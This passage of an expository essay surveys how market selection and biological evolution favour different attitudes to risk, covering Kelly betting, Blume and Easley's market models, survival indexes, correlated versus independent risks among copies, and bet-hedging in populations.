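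The value of saving lives might also have an upper limit. Carlsmith notes that without one, maximizing expected utility leads to fanaticism, where a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any guaranteed outcome, however good. A limit prevents this. For example, saving N lives might have a value of N/(N + k), where k is a constant, which has the same form as Samuelson's bounded utility function. If lives saved are proportional to money, the altruist's relative risk aversion is 2N/(N + k), which rises from near 0 for a small fund to near 2 for a very large one.

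Such a limit has a drawback that the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas call timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. Under the formula above, saving 999,000 people already has 99.9% of the maximum value, so no larger number of lives would justify cutting the chance of success by a thousandth. An agent without this timidity may have to be reckless, and give up 100 more years of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer one.

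## Which traders gain wealth when their own bets set the prices

Breiman proved his theorem for odds that stay the same however much anyone bets. In a market, prices depend on what traders buy, so a betting rule that makes its users rich also changes the odds they face. Market selection is economists' term for the resulting shift of wealth from some kinds of trader to others.

The idea began as a defence of economic theory. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to maximize profits. The economist Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that realized profits determine which firms survive, whatever their managers were thinking. Milton Friedman concluded in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit maximizers, because the others lose resources. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's, because it required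 a firm only to do better than its actual competitors. Other economists extended the argument to investors, expecting good forecasters to grow rich and make prices more accurate, but these arguments do not establish which attitude to risk makes an investor rich.

### Prices as averages of bets

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyze a simple market with one contract for each possible outcome of a round, which pays only if that outcome occurs. Suppose every trader consumes the same share of their wealth each round and divides the rest among the contracts. Those who bet on the winning outcome split the whole payoff in proportion to their stakes in it, as in pool betting at a racetrack.

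Let r be a trader's share of total wealth and a the part of its investment that it puts on heads. The price of heads, as a share of all the money invested, is

m = r1 × a1 + r2 × a2 + …,

which is the average bet weighted by wealth. A trader's share of total wealth then becomes

r × a/m after heads, and r × (1 − a)/(1 − m) after tails.

Two equally rich traders bet on the 60% coin. The Kelly trader knows the odds and bets 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails. The other thinks the coin is fair and bets half on each. Their bets set the price of heads at 0.55 and the price of tails at 0.45. After heads, the Kelly trader's share of the traders' combined wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.60/0.55, or 54.5%. After tails, it falls to 0.5 × 0.40/0.45, or 44.4%.

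A statistician who starts out equally unsure whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time would calculate the same numbers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 60% hypothesis rises to 54.5% after one head and falls to 44.4% after one tail. The traders' wealth shares match these probabilities, and the price of heads equals the statistician's forecast of heads. Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner, although no trader needs to learn anything. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Kelly trader owns 88% of the wealth and the price of heads is 0.588.

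Both traders face the same price, so it cancels out of the ratio of their wealth. That ratio changes exactly as it would at fixed odds, by 2% a round in typical runs. The Kelly trader's own gains shrink as its share of the wealth rises, because the other trader has less left to lose. Its share grows by about 0.5% a round when the price is 0.55, but by only 0.03% when the price is 0.588.

If nobody bets the true probabilities, wealth moves to the trader whose bets are closest to them, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A trader who puts 55% on heads takes over the market from one who puts 70%, and the price of heads settles at 0.55. Alchian compared this kind of competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

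### When accurate traders lose

Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result in 1992. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader does this, the one with the best forecasts does not necessarily win.

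The reason is that bets depend on tastes as well as beliefs. Tastes make no difference when the total payoff is the same after heads and tails and everyone knows the odds. The price of heads is then 0.6, every risk-averse trader bets 60% on heads to avoid all risk, and wealth shares never change. Tastes begin to matter when the total payoff depends on the toss.

Suppose the total payoff is 2 after heads and 1 after tails, and the Kelly trader owns almost all the wealth. Each trader maximizes the expected utility of its wealth after the next round. The Kelly trader still bets 60% on heads, because the total payoff adds the same amount to the logarithm of its wealth however it bets. A trader with a relative risk aversion of 2 wants more protection against tails, when everyone is poorer, and bets only 51.5% on heads, while one with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 bets 75%. Both know the true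 odds, yet the cautious trader's share of wealth typically halves every 47 rounds and the bold trader's every 13.

A trader can benefit from being wrong about the odds. If a trader with a relative risk aversion of 2 wrongly believes that heads has a 75% chance, its optimism exactly offsets its caution, so it bets 60% on heads. It keeps its share of wealth against the Kelly trader and drives out an equally cautious trader who knows the odds. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) gives similar examples of optimism offsetting risk aversion.

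J. Bradford De Long and colleagues pointed out in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns by taking more risk. Blume and Easley replied, citing Breiman, that average returns do not determine which traders survive.

### A risk-neutral trader who knows the odds

At fixed odds, a risk-neutral bettor stakes everything on heads every round when a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and is almost surely ruined. In a market, the bettor's own bets raise the price of heads, which can prevent ruin.

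In this example, the total payoff is again constant, and a risk-neutral trader who knows the odds competes against the trader who bets half on each side. If the risk-neutral trader owns less than 20% of the wealth, the price of heads stays below its probability of 0.6 even when that trader bets everything on heads. The risk-neutral trader therefore bets everything on heads and loses all its wealth at the first tail.

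If the risk-neutral trader owns more than 20% of the wealth, betting everything on heads would push the price above 0.6 and make heads a bad bet. The market clears only at a price of 0.6, where the trader finds every bet equally good and takes whatever position balances the market. If it owns half the wealth, it puts 70% of its own wealth on heads.

At a price of 0.6, no favourable bet is left. A Kelly trader who joins this market bets 60% of its wealth on heads and the rest on tails, in line with the prices, so its share of wealth never changes. It gains nothing from knowing the true probability, because the risk-neutral trader has already moved the price to that level.

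The risk-neutral trader makes fair bets against a trader whose beliefs are wrong. Its average share of wealth stays constant while it owns more than 20% and rises slightly when it owns less. It eventually owns either everything or nothing, so if it starts with half the wealth, its chance of taking over the market is slightly more than one half. A Kelly trader in its place would take over almost surely.

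A risky economy is harsher. If the total payoff is again 2 after heads and 1 after tails, a rich risk-neutral trader compares contracts by their average payoff. This fixes the price of heads at

(0.6 × 2)/(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75.

A Kelly trader who bets 60% on heads at the price of 0.75 multiplies its share of wealth by 0.8 after heads and by 1.6 after tails, a typical gain of 5.4% a round. In effect, the risk-neutral trader pays the Kelly trader for the chance to carry the economy's risk. As the Kelly trader grows richer, the risk-neutral trader has to bet a larger fraction of its wealth on heads to keep the price at 0.75. Once the risk-neutral trader's share of wealth falls below 37.5%, it bets everything on heads and is ruined by the next tail, which eventually happens with probability one.

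When traders save at the same rate, a risk-neutral trader who knows the odds can survive alongside a Kelly trader only if the economy as a whole carries no risk. Stock markets carry such risk because most companies do badly in the same recessions.

### Rules that survive against any competitors

Real assets usually pay off in more than one outcome, and real traders may follow rules of thumb that don't maximize any utility function. Evolutionary finance studies how such rules compete for wealth. Its main result concerns a rule that divides money among assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs. An asset's expected relative payoff is the share of all payoffs that it provides on average.

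For example, suppose good and bad years are equally likely. One company pays 3 in good years and nothing in bad years, and a second always pays 1. The first company pays three-quarters of the total in good years and none of it in bad years, so its expected relative payoff is 37.5%. The rule therefore puts 37.5% of wealth into the first company, even though it pays 1.5 on average and the second pays 1.

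Blume and Easley report two results about this rule when all traders save the same share of their wealth. Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found in 2005 that it drives out other rules that ignore current prices, as long as those rules do not together come to hold the market portfolio. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found in 2006 that it is evolutionarily stable, biologists' term for a strategy that rare newcomers cannot displace. When each asset pays in only one outcome, the rule reduces to betting the true probabilities.

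Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2020), in *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, add a bank account, so investors can hold cash. They construct the only strategy for which the expected logarithm of the investor's share of total wealth never falls, whatever the others do. An investor who uses it almost surely keeps a share above some positive level. The share tends to one if the squared differences between the investor's portfolio and the others' combined portfolio add up to infinity, a condition that resembles Breiman's on a rival's shortfalls.

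These guarantees do not prevent the optimal strategy from losing to one competitor when another overpays. In one of the paper's examples, three investors have one unit of money each and can buy an asset that pays one unit for certain. The first follows the optimal strategy and invests a third of a unit. If the second puts everything into the asset and the third holds cash, the price rises to 4/3 units. The first investor then ends with 11/12 of a unit, while the third still has a full unit.

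The other weakness is that an investor may keep a stable share of total wealth while that total becomes very small. In another example, one investor uses the optimal strategy and a second keeps investing slightly too much in an asset with a poor payoff. Their total wealth shrinks to nothing, though the first investor keeps a positive share of it throughout. Someone who held only cash would have kept their money. At fixed odds the Kelly rule maximizes the growth of wealth, but when prices depend on everyone's bets, maximizing one's share and maximizing one's wealth can require different strategies.

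Zhitlukhin (2021), in *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices*, gives a strategy for surviving in such markets. The investor works out the prices that would hold if everyone used this strategy, then bets by the Kelly rule as if those were the actual prices. This requires knowing the distribution of payoffs and the total wealth in the market, but not other investors' strategies. The approach generalizes Kelly's advice to ignore the posted odds.

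### A simulated stock market

Chen and Huang, in *Risk Preference and Survival Dynamics*, tested the same question with software agents that did not know the odds and could not solve for the best strategy. The agents used genetic algorithms, which search by varying and recombining the more successful candidates, to improve their forecasts and their decisions about saving and investing.

In the first experiment, 40 agents of eight types traded for 500 periods, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs. One type had logarithmic utility. The others included agents with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, risk-neutral agents, agents with constant absolute risk aversion, and followers of the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of share prices. The log agents took nearly all the wealth. Agents with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 sometimes kept their share for the first 100 periods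 before it declined.

The second experiment used 55 agents whose relative risk aversion ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Within 100 periods, all agents below 0.6 lost their wealth, and the least risk-averse lost it fastest. Agents with a risk aversion of 0.9 did as well as the log agents and sometimes better.

Chen and Huang conclude that agents need a relative risk aversion close to 1 to survive. Their results support this for bolder agents, those below 1, but the second experiment included no agents above 1, so it did not test whether moderately cautious agents, at 1.5 or 2, would also have survived. In theory, such agents should fall behind slowly, as the cautious trader above did, so 100 periods might have been too few to show whether they survive.

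### When traders choose how much to save

The results for equal saving don't account for traders' decisions about how much to save. Someone who expects high returns may consume less now to invest more, and a trader who invests badly but saves heavily can still gain wealth relative to one who invests well but saves little.

Sandroni studied traders who choose both how much to save and how to invest, and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the analysis. Each trader maximizes the expected sum of utility from consumption over an endless future. Utility from consumption one round later counts β times as much, where the discount factor β is below one and measures the trader's patience. Markets are complete (traders can bet on every possible outcome), and total consumption stays between fixed positive limits.

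Each trader buys consumption for every possible future until its marginal utility there, weighted by discounting and by the probability it assigns to that future, is proportional to the price. Everyone faces the same prices, so for any two traders

u1′(c1)/u2′(c2) = constant × (β2/β1)^t × (P2/P1),

where c is consumption in round t and P is the probability that each trader had assigned to the sequence of outcomes so far. If the right side grows without limit, trader 1 must vanish. Trader 2 cannot consume more than the total, so its marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The ratio can then grow only if trader 1's marginal utility becomes infinite, which happens as its consumption goes to zero.

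When outcomes are independent and alike, the law of large numbers turns this into a comparison of survival indexes,

survival index = ln β − D,

where D is the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Patience can make up for error: a trader with β = 0.97 who believes the 60% coin is fair narrowly outlasts one with β = 0.95 who knows the odds. The utility function does not appear at all, so among equally patient traders who know the odds, none has an advantage from its attitude to risk.

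The next table shows why risk aversion does not affect which trader gains wealth. A small trader who knows the odds enters a market with a much richer trader, who thinks the coin is fair and whose bets set the price of heads at 0.5. The total payoff is constant and both traders have β = 0.9, so the rich trader saves 90% of its wealth each round.

| Relative risk aversion of the small trader | Share of wealth saved | Growth from its bets | Growth from saving more or less than the market | Total growth per round |
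|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.7% | −2.2% | +7.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | +0.1% | +3.9% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 90% | +2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 89.5% | +1.5% | −0.5% | 1.0% |

If all traders saved at the same rate, only the third column would matter, and the log trader would grow fastest. The trader with a score of 0.4 would lose wealth because it bets too much. But its low risk aversion also makes it save more, and the extra saving more than makes up for the loss. The trader with a score of 2 bets cautiously and saves a little less, but still gains on the market. Risk aversion affects how fast these traders' wealth grows or shrinks, but which of the two happens depends only on whose beliefs are better.

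The theorem assumes that marginal utility falls as consumption rises and becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Linear utility breaks both assumptions because a risk-neutral trader's marginal utility is constant, so the step that infers zero consumption from infinite marginal utility fails. Such a trader is also willing to consume nothing in some rounds.

A risk-neutral trader and a log trader can both survive indefinitely if they know the odds and are equally patient. Suppose total consumption is 2 after heads and 1 after tails. The risk-neutral trader will sell insurance at fair prices, so the log trader buys a constant level of consumption, say 0.8 a round. The risk-neutral trader consumes the rest, 1.2 after heads and 0.2 after tails.

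In this same risky economy, a risk-neutral trader with a fixed saving rate is almost surely ruined. Here, the risk-neutral trader instead absorbs a bad round by consuming less, so its capital stays intact. But if its beliefs are less accurate than the log trader's, it still ends up consuming nothing.

### Growing economies

The theorem also assumes that total consumption stays within limits, and most economies have grown for a long time. Hongjun Yan derived a survival index for a growing economy in a 2008 paper. For traders with constant relative risk aversion γ, Blume and Easley's version for separate rounds amounts to

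survival index = ln β − D − γ × g,

where g is the average growth in the logarithm of total consumption. A trader who keeps a constant share of a growing total sees its marginal utility fall by γ × g a round. The larger γ is, the less it cares about extra consumption in a richer future, and the less it saves for it.

Lower risk aversion therefore helps in a growing economy. If consumption grows by 3% a round, a log trader who thinks the 60% coin is fair outlasts an equally patient trader who knows the odds but has a relative risk aversion of 2. By the same formula, a trader with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 outlasts a log trader with the same beliefs and patience. A risk-neutral trader who knows the odds does best, as long as the economy grows no faster than that trader discounts the future. In the insurance example, the log trader keeps its constant 0.8 a round, while the risk-neutral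 trader receives all the growth. In a shrinking economy, higher risk aversion helps instead.

Blume and Easley warn against reading this as a reward for taking risks, because the same result holds in an economy with no uncertainty. In these models, a single number, γ, sets both how much traders dislike risk and how unwilling they are to let consumption vary over time. Growth favours traders who are willing to postpone consumption, and the model makes those same traders tolerant of risk.

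In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (working paper 2011, revised and published 2020), Borovička uses separate parameters for risk aversion and willingness to postpone consumption. His two traders have the same preferences but disagree about how fast the economy will grow. When risk aversion is high, risky assets have to offer high returns, which benefits an optimist who holds more of them. When traders are very willing to postpone consumption, a trader who expects a high return on their own portfolio saves more. With ordinary expected utility, these two effects offset each other and the trader with the better beliefs wins.

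When risk aversion and willingness to postpone consumption vary separately, both traders can survive, and if risk aversion is high enough, an optimist with wrong beliefs ends up with almost all the wealth. Borovička finds that both survive at values economists consider plausible in asset-pricing models. Dindo reaches similar conclusions with a different method. If the traders' willingness to postpone consumption leads them all to save the same share of their wealth, the outcome depends on whose bets are closest to the Kelly bets, as in Blume and Easley's 1992 model.

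### Missing markets, many types and new traders

Selection for accurate beliefs also depends on traders being able to bet against people who are wrong. Blume and Easley describe a market with a single asset that doubles the money invested in it. One trader knows this, and another always expects the money to triple. Both have a relative risk aversion of 0.5, so the higher expected return leads the optimist to save 37.5% of its wealth each round, while the accurate trader saves 25%. They start with equal wealth, but after ten rounds the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total, because no contract lets it profit from the optimist's mistake. With logarithmic utility and the same patience, the accurate trader would save 35%, which is still less than the optimist saves.

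A large group of traders with varied beliefs can have a similar effect. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) compares a group that knows the true probabilities with a group whose members each hold a different fixed belief, together covering every possible frequency. Whatever happens, some members of the second group are nearly right by luck, and the group as a whole bets as well as the first. If everyone's relative risk aversion is below 1, the second group also saves more, because each member expects high returns from its own forecast, and it slowly acquires all the wealth. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the informed group's consumption relative to the other's falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

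Traders can also influence prices after losing nearly all their wealth. Massari credits this finding to a 2006 paper by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross and colleagues, which studied traders who consume only at the end. Prices can stay wrong if the traders losing their wealth are overconfident about assets that pay off only in extremely unlikely events. In a later working paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that accurate forecasters prevail if either total endowments or the traders' relative risk aversion stays within limits, but that the result does not extend much beyond these cases.

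All these results describe a fixed set of traders who live forever. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) occasionally replaces some traders with newcomers who start from random beliefs. In its model, the true probability of good news is the unweighted average of all traders' beliefs, while the market price is the average weighted by wealth. The price never converges to the true probability. Traders whose bold bets happen to pay off become very rich and pull the price towards their own opinions, and new traders arrive with new opinions before selection among the existing ones has finished.

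How quickly selection works therefore matters as much as which traders it favours. In the two-trader market with the 60% coin, the trader who wrongly thinks the coin is fair typically still owns 12% of the wealth after 100 rounds. If traders retire or new money arrives much sooner than that, a market can contain many traders who bet too much or too little, even though each would eventually lose to a Kelly trader.

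## Shared and independent risks in a population of copies

Each trader in these market models kept a single account, so a bad bet reduced everything the trader had. A population can spread its risks more widely. When a successful organism has offspring, or the owner of a profitable program runs more copies of it, the gains go into separate individuals that may face independent risks. Selection then acts on the type, meaning all the individuals that follow the same inherited or copied rule. A type takes over when its total grows faster than that of other types, even if many of its members fail.

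### A thousand all-in bettors

Suppose 1,000 copies of the all-in bettor each start with one unit of wealth and bet it on separate tosses of the 60% coin. About 600 win and double their money. Each winner then splits into two copies with one unit each, so about 1,200 copies start the next round. The number of winners has a standard deviation of only about 15, so the type reliably grows by about 20% a round.

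A rival type whose copies stake 20%, also on separate tosses, grows by about 4% a round, the average return on its bets. If each type starts with 1,000 units, the all-in type has about 6,200 after ten rounds and the rival about 1,480. After 20 rounds, the all-in type has 95% of the combined wealth.

A lone bettor's returns multiply from round to round, and the law of large numbers applies only across those rounds. When a type has many copies that bet on separate tosses, the law also applies within each round, where the copies' winnings add, so the type as a whole gets close to the average return every time. Kelly's gambler with a dollar a week was in a similar position, because one week's loss did not reduce the next week's stake.

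Separate tosses are not enough to protect the type unless winners also split. If the 1,000 bettors kept their winnings and staked the whole pile each time, all of them would probably be broke by round 15, and the chance rises to 96% by round 20. The type that splits would typically have 38,000 members by then. A winner that splits divides its larger fortune between two tosses. Samuelson drew the same distinction between adding risks and dividing them.

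A small type can still die out by bad luck. Let q be the chance that the line descended from a single all-in copy eventually disappears. Either the copy loses its first toss, or it wins and the lines of both new copies disappear, so

q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. Because the copies multiply on average, the smaller solution is the chance that a lineage starting from one copy dies out. The chance of extinction is 1.7% for a type that starts with ten copies and less than 1 in 10^176 for one that starts with 1,000, although about 667 of those 1,000 founders eventually have no descendants.

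If all the copies bet on the same toss, their number gives them no protection, because 1,000 copies then amount to one large bettor. The all-in type disappears at the first tails, after two and a half rounds on average. The type that stakes 20% typically grows by 2% a round and, by Breiman's theorem, outgrows a type with any other fixed stake.

### Growth for an individual and for a type

"Growth maximizing" can therefore mean two things. An individual growth maximizer maximizes the expected logarithm of its own wealth, so it stakes 20% on this coin no matter how its copies fare. A growth-maximizing type maximizes the expected logarithm of its members' total wealth, and the stake per member that achieves this depends on how the members' risks are correlated. With separate tosses, the type grows fastest if every member stakes everything, although each member then has a 40% chance of ruin in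 every round.

For a large type whose rounds are independent and alike, both cases follow from one formula:

growth rate of the type = E[ln(average growth factor of its members, given the shared conditions)].

Individual luck averages out across the population before the logarithm is taken, so selection favours risk neutrality towards it. Shared luck remains after this averaging, so the logarithm applies to it. Selection therefore favours the Kelly rule when risks are fully shared and members can divide their stakes freely.

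Many risks are only partly shared. Suppose each copy has some chance of betting on a common toss in a given round and otherwise tosses its own coin. Changing that chance leaves every copy winning 60% of the time but considerably changes the type's growth.

| Chance that a copy uses the common toss | Growth per round if copies stake 20% | Growth per round if copies stake everything | Best stake for the type |
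|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 8% | 83% |
| 75% | 2.9% | −12% | 36% |
| 100% | 2.0% | ruin at the first tails | 20% |

Staking everything remains best until the chance reaches about 46%, at which point the correlation between two copies' results is about 0.2. Knowing only the odds that a single copy faces is therefore not enough to work out which stake selection would favour. Copies of one AI model that made the same mistakes at the same time would belong near the bottom of the table.

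*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023) simulates growth in the individual sense. Five agents with different utility functions, from linear to roughly logarithmic, repeatedly chose between a certain change in wealth and a random one. There were five types of gamble, ranging from additive to compounding, and each was run 100,000 times. Price and Connaughton conclude that the agent whose utility function matched the gambles did best, which was the linear agent when gains added and the near-logarithmic one when they compounded. The pattern was clearer after 300 rounds than after 30.

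They did not define "best" precisely, and some bolder agents had a better chance of a very large fortune. The agents also never reproduced or competed, so the simulation does not show which types would take over a population. In the copying example, the bets compound for a bettor who keeps one pile, but splitting the pile turns them into many one-unit bets whose results add.

Price and Connaughton also found that agents with different attitudes to risk come to make the same choices as they grow richer, unless the gambles compound fully. In their example, an agent gains either 10 or 100 with equal probability. A linear agent values this gamble the same as a certain gain of 55. A logarithmic agent values it the same as a certain gain of 48 if it already has 100 units, and 54.9 if it has 10,000. When gains are additive, wealthy agents would therefore behave similarly despite their different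 risk attitudes, so selection would have little to act on.

### From seeds to attitudes to risk

In 1966 Dan Cohen analysed a case of shared risk, an annual plant whose seeds all face the same weather. Each year some seeds germinate and the rest stay dormant in the soil. Those that germinate multiply in a good year and leave no seeds in a bad one. The best share to germinate maximizes the expected logarithm of the number of seeds.

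This is Kelly's problem in another form. Suppose 60% of years are good, dormant seeds always survive, and a seed that germinates leaves two seeds in a good year. The best share to germinate is then 20%, the same as the best share to bet on the coin. If each germinating seed leaves 100 seeds in a good year instead, the best share is 59.6%, and as the yield grows further, the best share approaches 60%, the probability of a good year. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) cites Cohen's paper as a source of the idea of bet-hedging, in which a population gives up some average success to reduce the variation between years.

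In 1969, Richard Lewontin and Cohen modelled a population whose members all share a growth factor, drawn afresh each generation. They showed that the expected size of such a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. Likewise, if a type stakes half its wealth on a shared toss, its average wealth grows while its typical wealth shrinks. Heller and Nehama also credit Lewontin and Cohen with comparing the two kinds of risk. A population grows at the arithmetic mean of its members' offspring numbers if the risk is independent, and at the geometric mean if it is shared.

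The economist Arthur Robson used this comparison in 1996 to explain preferences. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a simple version of the model, in which a large population reproduces in separate generations and each individual is equally likely to have either of two numbers of offspring. In an example from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), the numbers are 2 and 4. The population then triples each generation if the risk is independent, but multiplies by only √8, or 2.83, if the risk is shared. After ten generations, the population with independent risk is 1.8 times as large as the other, though each individual faced the same odds in both. Robson concluded that evolution should make individuals more averse to shared risks than to independent ones, so their preferences would depend on other people's results as well as their own.

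In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Sinn (2003) studied the case in which risk is fully shared. In his model, generations are independent of one another, everyone in a population has the same luck within a generation, and the number of surviving children is proportional to the parents' resources. He excluded gambles that might wipe out the whole population, because a fixed chance of extinction in every generation makes eventual extinction certain, however fast the population grows.

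Sinn proved that when a population maximizes the expected logarithm of its resources, any rival whose growth rate stays lower by at least some fixed amount shrinks to zero in relative size, with a probability approaching one. As with two bettors on the coin, the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations has a mean that rises faster than its standard deviation. This requires a limit on the variance of the difference in log growth. Sinn instead limits the variance of the growth factors themselves, which is not quite sufficient. Breiman had already proved a stronger result for gamblers who face the same game every round.

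Such selection can be very slow. On a shared coin, it takes about 1,050 rounds for a type that stakes 20% to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one that stakes 10%. At one round per 25-year human generation, that is about 26,000 years, and the odds would have to stay the same throughout.

*The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) models both cases together. Individuals choose between two actions, and their offspring inherit the rule for choosing. If reproductive risks are independent, risk neutrality evolves because, as Zhang explained in an MIT Sloan press release (2014), "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us." Risk aversion evolves if individuals in the same generation share the risk.

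*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) calls the case for maximizing geometric-mean growth more compelling in biology than in finance, where this goal suits only investors with logarithmic utility. Samuelson's objection was about what a person should do, so it does not apply to a claim about which types will survive.

### Individuals that cannot divide their bets

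An animal cannot divide itself between two nesting sites the way a gambler can stake only part of a bankroll, but its type can still hedge if different members make different choices.

In another example from Brennan and Lo, action a leaves three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, while action b leaves three only in the generations when a leaves none. Always choosing a gives an individual the most offspring on average, 1.8. But if everyone faces the same conditions, a type that always chooses a dies out the first time a fails. The fastest-growing type has members who each choose a with 60% probability and b with 40%. It multiplies by 1.8 in generations when a succeeds and by 1.2 in the others, for typical growth of 53% a generation, even though its members average only 1.56 offspring. If conditions are independent across individuals, the type that always chooses a grows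 by 80% a generation and takes over.

This behaviour, which looks like a sacrifice for the group, also follows from counting an individual's success differently. Robson and Robalino report Philip Curry's 2001 result that the type that eventually dominates maximizes its offspring relative to the average in the rest of the population. In a population that already chooses a 60% of the time, action a yields 3/1.8 times the average in good generations, and action b yields 3/1.2 times the average in bad ones. Weighted by their probabilities, both equal one, so no individual can improve its relative number of offspring by changing its choice. The expected ratio in Breiman's proof is one for the same reason. Offspring count for more when other individuals have few, which is why a shared risk is worse than an independent one with the same odds.

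Heller and Nehama propose that a population could hedge by having members with different attitudes to risk. In each generation of their model, everyone chooses between a safe option and a risky one whose result is the same for all who take it. The risky option can also include independent luck, which makes the results only partly correlated. The model assumes that everyone is risk-neutral about the independent part.

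Suppose the safe option gives one offspring and the risky one gives an average of either four or a quarter, with equal probability. Samuelson offered Tom, Dick and Harriet a stock with the same odds. If everyone picks the same option, safe or risky, the population does not grow in the long run. If half take the risk each generation, the population multiplies by 2.5 or 0.625, so it typically grows by 25% a generation.

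In general, some members should take the risk as soon as its average result exceeds the safe number. The last member should join them only when the harmonic mean of the risky result is at least as large as the safe number. The harmonic mean of a risky result y is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. An individual with a relative risk aversion of 0 judges a gamble by its ordinary average, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 judges it by its harmonic mean. The best population therefore includes every level of relative risk aversion from 0 to 2.

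The ideal distribution is complicated, but in the 2021 draft of the paper, Heller and Nehama find by simulation that spreading relative risk aversion evenly between 0 and 2 achieves 99.85% of the best possible growth rate. For example, if the safe option gives two offspring and the risky one gives one or five with equal probability, two-thirds of the population should take the risk, and about 67% would with the even spread.

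The prediction assumes the same mix of attitudes in every generation, so children cannot simply copy their parents. If they did, bold individuals would become more common after good years and rarer after bad ones, and the mix would drift away from the best one. The model also allows only one risky option per generation. It offers a reason why people might differ in their attitudes to risk. Heller and Nehama say the predicted range fits measured attitudes reasonably well, but other explanations could produce a similar range.

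### Caution in small populations

Selection can also favour caution towards independent risks if the population is small. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated individuals that each inherited a number x between 0 and 1. Each individual gambled once in its life, winning 1/x with probability x and otherwise nothing, so every gamble paid 1 on average. An x near 1 made the gamble almost safe. Individuals had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the population size stayed fixed, and 1% of offspring received a new random x.

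In populations of 100, the average value of x rose to 0.69 over 950 generations, whereas without selection it would have stayed at 0.5. Populations of 5,000 and 10,000 showed little or no preference, and Hintze and colleagues conclude that caution evolves only in populations of fewer than 1,000. Caution also evolved in a population of 16,384 divided into 128 groups of 128, even with heavy migration between groups, because individuals competed for places only within their own group.

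The biologist John Gillespie had given an approximate formula for this effect in the 1970s:

effective fitness = average offspring − variance of offspring / population size.

When the next generation has a fixed number of places, each individual's share of them is its payoff divided by the total. A large win also raises that total, so doubling a payoff slightly less than doubles the winner's share. A gamble with x = 0.5 has a variance of 1, which lowers its fitness by 1% in a population of 100 but by only 0.01% in a population of 10,000. Hintze and colleagues' simulations fit an effect about half as large.

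A penalty of this size matters when the options have nearly equal averages, as these gambles did by design. On the 60% coin with separate tosses, Gillespie's formula implies that all-in copies have an advantage over copies that stake 20% unless the population is smaller than six. In the simulation, caution also faded when the gamble decided only a small part of an individual's payoff, or when individuals repeated it many times in their lives. Hintze and colleagues therefore suggest that rare events with large effects on reproduction, such as competition for mates, could have made humans cautious.

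*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) reports a more recent simulation that produced the opposite attitude. Strategies reproduced in proportion to the average payoff of their choices, which should favour risk neutrality, but the agents made random errors, more often when two options seemed close in value. The simulation ran 1,000 competing strategies in each of 10,000 environments, and the winners tended to be risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu found that these strategies won because they tracked differences in expected value more precisely and so made fewer errors.

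### Inherited luck and overlapping generations

A type's growth depends on how luck is distributed over time as well as across individuals. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) considers luck that tends to pass from parent to child, for instance because they live in the same place. A type grows faster under this kind of risk than under either shared or independent risk. Suppose half of a type's lines multiply by 1.4 every generation and the other half by 1. The type grows by 20% at first, but the lucky lines become a larger share of it each generation, so its growth rate approaches 40%. Selection would then favour gambles with a small chance of a large, lasting advantage.

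The penalty for shared risk can also disappear if births and deaths happen continuously. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which conditions switch at random between two states, each with its own growth rate for the whole population. In the long run, the population spends half its time in each state and grows at the ordinary average of the two rates, so the shared risk doesn't reduce its growth. That model assumes that birth and death rates are the same at every age. In *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019), Robson and Larry Samuelson let these rates depend on age, and independent risk is then usually, though not always, better. Sharing the coin flip still lowers growth in any case, because a loss takes every copy's stake at the same moment.

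In all these models, the number of offspring also depends on resources or payoffs, usually in direct proportion. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* reports qualitatively different results when only the most successful individuals reproduce.

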